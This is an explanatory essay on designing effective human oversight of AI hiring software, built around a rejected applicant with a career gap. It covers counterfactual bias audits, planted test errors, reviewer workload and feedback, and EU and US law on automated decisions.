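Dana's CV contains a gap and an explanation for it, so a careful recruiter can find the mistake in her file. Many biased decisions leave no such evidence in the file. Suppose a recruiter fills the last interview slot for each of 100 vacancies by choosing between a man and a woman who are equally good, and picks the man 65 times. The chance that a recruiter with no preference would pick the man at least 65 times is less than 1 in 500, so the choices together are strong evidence of bias. But a colleague who spent an hour on any one pair of files would find two good candidates and a reasonable decision.

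Deciding first, reading evidence and answering questions all focus the recruiter on one file. To catch bias that a single file does not reveal, an employer has to bring in information from outside the file or remove information that invites the bias.

### How careful reasoning can justify a preference

More thought can even make a biased choice easier to defend. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to judge applicants for police chief, some of whom were streetwise and others more formally educated. People changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever credentials the man had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. In a further experiment, people who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate.

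*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which people similarly made choices based partly on group membership, then cited more acceptable criteria that made the choice look unbiased.

The police-chief result has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann himself, repeated parts of the original work with a larger sample. Male evaluators slightly favoured women, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria evaluators chose, although people who considered themselves very objective chose criteria that favoured women. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to favour men.

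Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment, since those who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour women. Attitudes may also have changed in 15 years. Either way, an employer can't assume it knows which group its recruiters' reasoning will favour.

Tierney and colleagues report a test of committing to criteria first, in which parents and people who planned to have children evaluated research on whether day care or home care is better. Participants tended to find fault with the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs, but this tendency disappeared when they had to say which research method was more valid before they saw any results. The finding supports fixing criteria in advance, but only indirectly, because nobody in that experiment was choosing between applicants. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the hiring experiment in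 which people committed to criteria first.

### Criteria fixed before the recommendation appears

Suppose Dana scores 5 out of 5 for statistics and 3 for experience, while Mark scores 3 for statistics and 5 for experience. If statistics has a weight of *w* and experience has the rest, then

Dana's total is 5*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 2*w*, and Mark's is 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 2*w*.

Dana wins if *w* is above one half, and Mark wins if it is below. A recruiter who chooses *w* after meeting them can justify either result and sincerely believe the justification. If the employer has already set *w* at 0.6, Dana wins by 4.2 to 3.8 whatever the recruiter feels about career gaps.

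Before applications open, the employer would write down the criteria, their weights and descriptions of weak, adequate and strong answers. The recruiter would score Dana's answers against those descriptions with the red label hidden, and the dashboard would calculate the total before showing the label. A recruiter who then wanted to reject her would have to lower a particular score. This takes longer than deciding first, but it leaves the recruiter less room to come up with a new reason after seeing the label.

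Even with fixed criteria, a recruiter can be generous to Mark and strict with Dana on the same criterion. A criterion can also be bad in itself. If the employer gives points for "continuous employment", recruiters who apply it consistently will mark Dana down every time.

### Candidates side by side

Recruiters who see one applicant at a time have to compare each with an imagined typical applicant, and stereotypes can easily shape what they imagine. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested whether showing candidates together would help. Participants chose people to perform a maths or verbal task, knowing how well those people had done in an earlier round. Gender stereotypes about the task influenced participants when they considered a single candidate, but they relied mainly on past performance when they saw a man and a woman together.

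The dashboard could show Dana's answers next to those of an applicant who scored just above the cut-off. If the recruiter finds her answers at least as good and notices that her only obvious disadvantage is her career gap, the comparison has revealed a questionable reason for the rejection that neither file would have shown alone. However, the recruiter has to read a second file for every rejection checked this way.

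Seeing candidates together does not always help. The Americans in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues saw all five CVs together and still copied the AI's racial preference. The European professionals saw applicants in pairs, and those without AI still chose no better than chance. Bohnet's participants could see each candidate's earlier result on the same kind of task, which made the better candidate easy to identify. When two candidates are equally good, comparing them shows only that they are equal, and a red label or a stereotype can still decide the choice.

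### Hiding names and other group markers

A recruiter who does not know an applicant's sex or ethnicity cannot directly use either to break a tie. An employer anonymises applications by removing names, photographs, birth dates and pronouns before the recruiter opens them, and restores these details when it needs to contact the applicant.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a field experiment in which the French public employment service randomly sent employers either anonymous or ordinary CVs. Employers who received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, defined as people from immigrant families and residents of deprived neighbourhoods.

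One reason was that participation was voluntary, and the employers who agreed seem to have been treating minority candidates relatively well already, so anonymity took away an advantage. Another was that employers who could tell from a name that a candidate belonged to a minority had a reason to be lenient about weaknesses in the CV, such as patchy experience. The experiment therefore does not predict what would happen at a company whose recruiters discriminate against minorities. An employer that doesn't know which way its recruiters lean should first try anonymous files on a random half of its vacancies.

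Something similar could happen to Dana. A recruiter who knows that women leave work more often than men to look after relatives may be understanding about her three years away. But if anonymisation goes too far and deletes the line about caring for a parent because it hints at her sex, the recruiter will see an unexplained gap.

Deleting every hint of group membership is impossible anyway. A university society, a postcode or the gap itself can be a proxy, meaning a fact that can stand in for group membership because the two tend to go together. Software can pick up proxies that no recruiter would notice. Hiding Dana's name from the recruiter also does not change the score the software has given her.

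### Balanced shortlists

Some employers leave names visible and change the mix of people on the list. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested this for 14 occupations with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read eight fictional profiles and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers made the profiles similar in quality and randomly assigned men's and women's names to them. Women made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the list, and about 100 people judged each mix for each occupation.

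On an even list, participants with no preference would choose women half the time. Some of the results were:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women among those chosen from an even list |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% |

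In ten of the 14 occupations, choices from the even list did not differ significantly from chance. The exceptions were urologists and the last three occupations in the table. For urologists, the average was close to half, but six participants chose only men, compared with the one or two expected by chance. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 participants chose only women. Female participants favoured female obstetrician-gynaecologists whatever the mix on the list.

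Peng and colleagues conclude that balancing the list can correct bias in many occupations. Put more plainly, most people chose men and women roughly in proportion to the list. In seven occupations, this also held when women made up a quarter or three quarters of the list. If recruiters behave the same way, the software that compiles the shortlist largely determines who gets an interview. Balancing would then work by changing the software's selection rather than by making recruiters think.

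A modest bias can also produce a result that does not differ significantly from chance. With 100 people per list, the experiment could easily have missed a preference that lowered women's share from 50% to 46%, equivalent to a selection ratio of 0.85. In some occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences, which cancelled out. Those preferences would not balance out at an employer whose recruiters are mostly of one sex.

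The researchers also found significant bias in people's top two or four choices, but not in their first choices. They suggest that people pick the best candidate on merit and that bias affects their later choices. The figures barely support this. Women were 59% of first choices and 60% of the top four for obstetrician-gynaecologists, and 45% of both for dermatologists. The same preference is harder to detect in first choices because they provide much less data.

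Participants were recommending a professional to a friend, not hiring one. A person may reasonably think a friend would prefer a female gynaecologist, but a hospital has other things to consider. The candidates were also equally good by design. An employer that insists on equal numbers of men and women on a list of plumbers will have to find more women to apply or pass over better-qualified men.

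LinkedIn used a milder rule in its recruiting service. If 30% of the profiles that match a search belong to women, about 30% of the candidates on each page of results are women. This removes any skew the ranking adds, without requiring an even split. It would not help where the search itself unfairly excludes women, for instance by requiring unbroken employment.

### Selection rates on the recruiter's screen

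Instead of arranging the list, an employer could show recruiters the pattern in their own decisions. A dashboard panel would display each group's selection rate so far, and perhaps a warning when the ratio between the rates fell below 0.8.

The idea is appealing because recruiters seem unable to notice these patterns unaided. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could not say accurately how much the AI had influenced them. But none of the three large hiring studies tested such a panel, and simple arithmetic suggests it could easily mislead reviewers.

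Suppose a recruiter is fair and selects 20% of men and 20% of women on average. After 50 applicants of each sex, the women's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the men's about 28% of the time by chance. After 500 of each, this happens about 4% of the time. A panel that updates after every file would therefore wrongly flag many fair recruiters as biased in their first week, and they would learn to ignore it.

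A recruiter who takes the warning seriously may do something worse and advance the next few women. This is the easiest response because the panel shows that too few women are advancing but not which rejections were mistakes. It repairs the ratio without correcting any of the earlier errors, so it doesn't help Dana, whom the recruiter rejected on Monday.

A more useful panel would pool many vacancies, include only applicants who meet the job's basic requirements, and show the ratio before and after review. If the ratio is 0.85 for the software's recommendations and 0.72 for the final decisions, the recruiter's overrides have widened the gap, and the files to re-examine are the overrides. If both ratios are 0.72, the problem lies in recommendations that the recruiter accepted.

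### Changing the group marker and scoring again

Counterfactual testing can turn a pattern across thousands of files into a list of particular ones. The employer makes a copy of an application, changes the facts that indicate the person's group, leaves everything else alone and has the software score the copy. If *s*(*x*) is the original score and *s*(*x*′) is the score of the altered copy, the shift is

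Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′).

A negative shift means the group markers lowered the person's score. A shift matters most when it crosses the cut-off, so that the software rejects the original but recommends the copy. The employer needs to send only those files to a recruiter.

Barach (2026) reports in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts, in either direction, found 55% of the candidates whom the group markers had harmed. Reviewing a random 5% found 6%, as did giving priority to members of disadvantaged groups.

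No applicants or recruiters took part. The main data came from Adult, a public set of US census records often used to test fairness methods. Barach trained a simple statistical model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as a decision to advance the candidate. The model used education, working hours and type of employer, along with sex, race and whether the person was over 40. It was extremely biased, advancing women at 0.078 times the rate for men.

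The test covered 14,653 decisions, of which 0.90%, or about 130, were harmful. Barach counts a decision as harmful when the model rejects the person but would advance them if their group markers were changed to those of the favoured group. The audit calculates this for every file, so it finds harmful decisions by definition. Comparing it with random review therefore provides no independent evidence that the method finds people who deserved to advance.

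By the same definition, an employer could do much better than 55% by sending reviewers only the rejections that turned into recommendations, whatever the size of the shift. That list would contain 0.90% of decisions and all of the harmed candidates. Sorting by the size of the shift is much less efficient beyond the first few files. Reviewers would find half of the harmed candidates by checking 1% of decisions, but would have to check 34% to find four fifths.

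The substitution changed the outcome of 8.0% of decisions, so the 7.1% that were not harmful must have changed from "advance" to "reject". That is more than half of everyone the model advanced. Giving people the favoured group's markers should rarely lower their scores, so an employer would need to check how the method chooses those markers before relying on its results.

The method also assumes that the employer can rescore altered applications and knows which facts to alter. In the census data, sex was a separate entry that the auditor could switch. Hiring software may have no such entry, so the employer would have to change Dana's first name, her pronouns and perhaps the name of her school. If the software is penalising her career gap, her score may stay at 0.43 after these changes, and the employer may wrongly conclude that her sex made no difference. Her score rises to 0.65 only when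 the employer also removes the gap, which it will do only if it already suspects that gaps are a proxy for sex.

Barach found that reversing every decision that the substitution had changed raised the selection ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The remaining difference came through education and working hours, which the audit treated as legitimate qualifications. The calculation can't determine whether working long hours is a qualification or a proxy, so a person has to decide.

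The explanation that reviewers see next also needs care. In one example from the census data, a rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 out of 100 when the group markers changed. The explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, only a little over half of the difference, because it was based on a simplified version of the model. A recruiter may not notice that the figures don't add up to the full difference. Barach leaves to future research whether such explanations change reviewers' decisions.

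### Who should see group data

An employer needs data on applicants' sex and ethnicity for much of this, but the person deciding about Dana usually does not. Showing the reviewer that data could give Dana's sex or ethnicity more weight in the decision, which anonymisation tries to prevent. It can also create a legal problem.

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that an employer can defend a neutral rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Direct discrimination does not require intent to discriminate. A recruiter who sees a low selection rate for women and rejects a better-qualified man to improve it may therefore replace possible indirect discrimination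 with direct discrimination.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 similarly prohibits American employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The court required strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for discrimination. An employer takes less legal risk if it uses group data to find a faulty criterion and then corrects it for everyone.

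The law does not set a single numerical target, either. Meding notes that some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, which lets people pick whichever one makes their system look fair. A recruiter who sees several ratios could do the same, so the employer should choose the measure before anyone sees the results.

These limits are a reason to divide the information between two people. A supervisor would see the selection rates, the counterfactual test results, and group data that never reaches the scoring software. The recruiter would receive Dana's file with her name hidden and be asked to reconsider whether her career gap matters for the job. The request should not mention that women are being selected at a lower rate, and the supervisor should also send files from some men with similar gaps, so that a request for review does not reveal the applicant's sex.

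## Workload, test cases, feedback and authority to overrule

Asking a recruiter to reconsider Dana's career gap will achieve little if the recruiter has 400 other files to close by Friday. A well-chosen question or a hidden label will achieve little then, too. These designs help only if reviewers have time to read, learn from their mistakes and have the authority to change the outcome.

### How many hours a review takes

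Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the software rejects 400 of them, close to the average share below the cut-off in the pymetrics data. The review would take this long:

| Files reviewed | 1 minute each | 4 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 17 hours | 67 hours | 167 hours |
| The 400 rejections | 7 hours | 27 hours | 67 hours |
| 100 chosen rejections | 1.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 17 hours |

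One minute is enough for a recruiter to glance at the label and the CV. Ten minutes might be enough to score each answer against written criteria, but doing this for every applicant would take more than four working weeks. An employer that buys the software to avoid 67 hours of reading and then spends 27 hours on review saves 40 hours. If it budgeted to save all 67, nobody will have time to read the rejections.

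Suppose that 60 of the 400 rejections are wrong and the recruiter has one eight-hour day to review them. At one minute per file, the recruiter can open all 400, but would find only six errors if a quick look catches one in ten. At four minutes per file, the recruiter can read 120. A random 120 would contain about 18 errors, and a recruiter who noticed half of them would find nine. At ten minutes per file, the recruiter can read only 48, which would contain about seven errors, so even a perfect reader would find fewer than nine. The detection rates are invented, but any employer with a fixed number of hours has to choose between reading more files and reading each one more carefully.

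Choosing the right files can help more than either. If confidence scores or counterfactual tests produce a list of 120 files that contains 30 of the 60 errors, the same recruiter finds 15. The other 30 errors are in the 280 files that nobody opens, so a better interface wouldn't catch them. The recruiter should also open some of those 280 at random. Opening 20 would take 80 minutes and have about a 90% chance of including at least one error. If these checks keep turning up errors, the method of choosing files is missing errors it should catch.

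### Why people miss rare errors

As software improves, wrong rejections become rarer, and people are bad at spotting things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

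In later experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mostly made people less willing to say "yes". They missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms, as if they needed stronger evidence before reporting anything. Short periods with common targets and feedback on their answers helped them afterwards, when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

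Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known results into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert:

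1. The X-ray software holds a library of images of guns, knives and bombs.
2. While a screener checks real luggage, the software occasionally adds one of these images to the picture of a passenger's bag.
3. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat.
4. A screener who reports the threat learns that it was artificial and checks the bag again without it. A screener who clears the bag learns that they missed one.
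5. The software records the result, and supervisors can use the records to decide who needs more training.

Screeners therefore see threats more often than they would in real luggage, and they get immediate feedback. The airport also finds out how many threats its screeners miss, which it could never learn from the bags they wrongly let through.

### Planting wrong recommendations in hiring

A hiring version would need files for which the employer knows the right answer. The employer could take the old application of someone who has since done the job well, change the identifying details with that person's permission, and attach a red label. The file would appear in a recruiter's queue like any other. A recruiter who rejected it would immediately learn that it was a test and see what they had overlooked.

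The employer would also have to plant unsuitable applicants with correct red labels. Otherwise a recruiter could get a perfect score by overriding every label that looked like a test. To check for selective adherence, the employer could send some recruiters a file under Dana's name and others the same file under Mark's.

Judging individual recruiters this way takes months. If a recruiter reviews 400 files a week and one in 50 is a planted error, they see only eight planted errors a week, or 96 in 12 weeks. If they catch 40% of those, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

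Errors would still be rare at this planting rate. If 20 of 1,000 rejections are wrong, planting 20 more errors raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 4%. In the earlier cost-benefit example, the recruiter checked files only when more than 20% of recommendations were wrong. To reach that level, the employer would have to plant 225 errors for every 1,000 real files. So planted errors would have to work mainly by raising the stakes of missing one, because the recruiter knows that somebody will notice.

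A successful employee's old application is a less reliable test case than a gun in a suitcase, because the application may have looked weak to any sensible reader. The employer can avoid this problem by planting only clear mistakes, such as a rejection for lacking a licence that the CV lists. However, recruiters may then become very good at spotting missed licences while still accepting every label that penalises a career gap. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that reviewers catch bias, although a low score would be strong evidence that they don't.

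Recruiters might also learn to recognise the planted files and might resent being tested in secret. Telling them about the method in advance would help, as would using the results for training rather than pay. The employer should never put a false red label on a current applicant's file, since that person could lose an interview if the correction failed. The evidence for the prevalence effect comes from people searching images for objects. Reading a CV is a different task, so an employer should try the method on a small scale before relying on it.

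### Feedback

Outside such tests, recruiters get very little feedback. Most experiments on human-AI decisions provide none, which may make people look worse at using AI than they could be. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined the same studies to see whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study, people judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies told at least some participants the right answer after each case.

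The table compares the performance of people working with AI to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Zero means equal performance, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback had no detectable effect. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because someone who has seen a fluent explanation turn out to be wrong has a reason to check the next one.

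But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The +0.30 comes from 24 results and has a plausible range of −0.18 to +0.48, so it does not establish that people working with AI, given feedback and explanations, outperform the better of the person or the AI alone. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, the direction of the results stayed the same, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

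Delayed, noisy feedback makes learning difficult. Hiring has both problems, and a worse one is that recruiters don't find out how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose a recruiter reviews 400 applicants with red labels, accepting the label for 380 and overriding it for 20. Of the 20 who advance, eight do well and 12 do badly. Of the 380 who are rejected, 50 would have done well. The recruiter hears about the 12 apparent mistakes but none of the 50 missed candidates, and will probably conclude that the software is usually right and override it less. Feedback that covers only the people who advance could therefore make recruiters more deferential.

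To learn how rejected applicants would have done, the employer has to interview a random sample of the people it would have rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. This is expensive and slow to give a clear answer. If three out of 20 do well, the true share among all those rejected could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. A cheaper substitute is to have a second recruiter judge a few files each week without seeing the labels, then discuss any disagreements with the first. The recruiters get feedback within days, but they learn only whether a colleague agrees with them, not whether they were right.

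### The reviewer's job

A recruiter with enough time may still misunderstand the task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking the answers themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. Afterwards they thought this approach was inefficient and that they could not have checked everything. One participant said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they fell back into old habits.

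The participants then suggested checking only some answers, for example those with zero or full marks, or those where a few lost points would make a student fail. Two of the four groups designed an interface with a button to finish the whole task but no "accept" button for individual tests. The workshops collected experiences and ideas, so they don't show which approach would find the most errors.

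Removing the button suits a supervisor who samples an AI's work, but in hiring it could let a recruiter decide Dana's application and 399 others with one click. Deciding first also requires something close to the participants' old habit of marking each answer. An employer therefore has to tell recruiters which files they are deciding and which they are only sampling, and give them enough time for each task.

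Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied such work over several months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. The tutors read students' conversations with the assistant afterwards and commented on its behaviour, so they were supervisors rather than reviewers. The required minimum of five conversations a week per tutor would have covered at most 480 of the 2,493 conversations in twelve weeks, about a fifth.

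After six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to read
- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
- messages to students
- a revision of the AI's instructions based on the tutors' comments so far

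The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but all but one also rated the work as the same or worse for connecting them with other people. The study was small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The researchers studied how the work felt and did not measure how many bad answers the tutors caught.

The interface could not fix two of the problems. The researchers used the tutors' comments to change the AI only once, so most of the tutors' work had no visible effect. Also, nobody had decided how the AI should behave. One tutor noticed that they had considered something a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where they disagree, but that someone in charge has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it.

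Recruiters face both problems. If one recruiter thinks three years of caring for a parent should count against Dana and another does not, a better dashboard won't settle this. The employer has to decide and write down its decision. It should also tell recruiters what happened to the people they advanced, and correct the software when their overrides reveal a fault. Otherwise a recruiter may have to fix the same mistake every week, and will eventually stop.

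### The power to change the outcome

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that must all be met for oversight to be effective. As Faas and colleagues summarise them, the overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it (epistemic access), control over their own actions, which tiredness can weaken (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

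An override button gives a recruiter less power over the outcome than it seems to. Suppose the employer has 20 interview slots and the software has filled them all with candidates it rated green. To interview Dana, the recruiter has to remove someone else, and may need the hiring manager's consent. The employer could make overrides effective by reserving two of the 20 slots for them.

If an override needs a manager's signature but a rejection does not, accepting the red label is easier. In Allegheny County, for example, screeners need a supervisor's approval to close a report that the software labels a mandatory investigation. An employer could instead require a second person to approve rejections on its list of doubtful files. This would double the work on those files, which is another reason to keep the list short.

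### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers, here the employers, must do, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover the four conditions unevenly:

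| Condition | What Dana's recruiter needs | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to interview Dana that the hiring manager will respect | The ability to disregard, override or reverse the output; authority |
| Epistemic access | Dana's full file and an understanding of what the score measures | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits; competence and training |
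| Self-control | Enough time and a manageable workload | Awareness of automation bias; "necessary support" |
| Fitting intentions | A reason to look for mistakes | Nothing specific |

Awareness is a weak remedy for deference. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate followed it as much as others followed the fair version. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider has the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the employer controls their workload, training and accountability. Providers may think a warning notice satisfies this duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it would not, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that employers plausibly share the duty.

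The Act also doesn't specify how long a review should take. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi criticise this omission in *Better Together?* (2025), a legal article that shares its title with the studies of hiring and child protection. "Necessary support" might include enough time, but an employer that allows 15 seconds per file breaks no specific rule. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often assume that an organisational chart proves they have human oversight.

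Employers have some time to improve because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The same amendment gives providers and deployers more scope to use sensitive personal data to detect bias when strictly necessary. The updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that by October 2026 only one of the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared, and it concerned quality management.

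According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged tool from 2026 for years without these duties applying.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

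Having a recruiter click "reject" may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank that then refused someone a loan. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, if an employer nearly always rejects people who score below 0.5, the vendor's score of 0.43 may itself be the decision about Dana. The case concerned credit, however, and a court would have to examine how much the recruiter relied on the score.

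California's test is more detailed. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. Employers already using such tools must comply from January 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at the red candidates before rejecting them, would probably fail this test.

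Under both the GDPR and the California rules, a decision with genuine human involvement can fall outside the rules on automated decisions. This gives employers a reason to provide a real review, but also a reason to present a formality as a real review. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI deals with this better. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the guidance focuses on the system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a tool may count as high-risk even if a person formally has the final say.

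### Rules that legitimise bad systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, but the policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend. The policies also shift blame for failures from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

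If Dana complains, the employer can reply that an experienced recruiter made the decision. This is formally true, but the recruiter spent four seconds on her file. Without the recruiter, the employer would have to defend the software.

*Better Together?* gives accountability as one reason for human oversight, since software can't be held liable. But holding a person accountable for a decision they could not properly review protects the employer more than the applicant. The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

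The law can demand evidence that oversight works, which is the best reply to Green. The EU briefing defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm and making decisions fairer, although it does not claim to interpret the law. Regulators could ask employers for the share of planted errors that recruiters catch, the share of correct recommendations they overrule, the time they spend on each file, and selection ratios before and after review.

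Green might not disagree. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online post that supports his position, describes his alternative as "institutional oversight", in which a public agency would have to justify and evaluate an algorithm, then submit it to democratic review and approval. Private employers don't answer to voters, so a regulator would have to review and approve their algorithms instead.

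Such evidence would be hard to use in court. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, so experts would have to look for signs such as very short review times. People may also disagree about what a fair result is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a vendor sets 0.8 as its minimum selection ratio, and the employer then interviews three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 0.75, which is below the minimum, but the employer may still consider the process fair. EU courts have tended to judge discrimination by context rather than by a fixed number.

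A regulator can avoid some of this by testing the review process as a whole instead of arguing about one rejection. It would have to set the tests itself, because an employer could plant errors that any recruiter would notice. It would also need to decide in advance what happens after a poor result. If recruiters catch only one planted error in ten, the employer should have to give them more time and authority and repeat the test, or stop telling applicants like Dana that a person made the decision.
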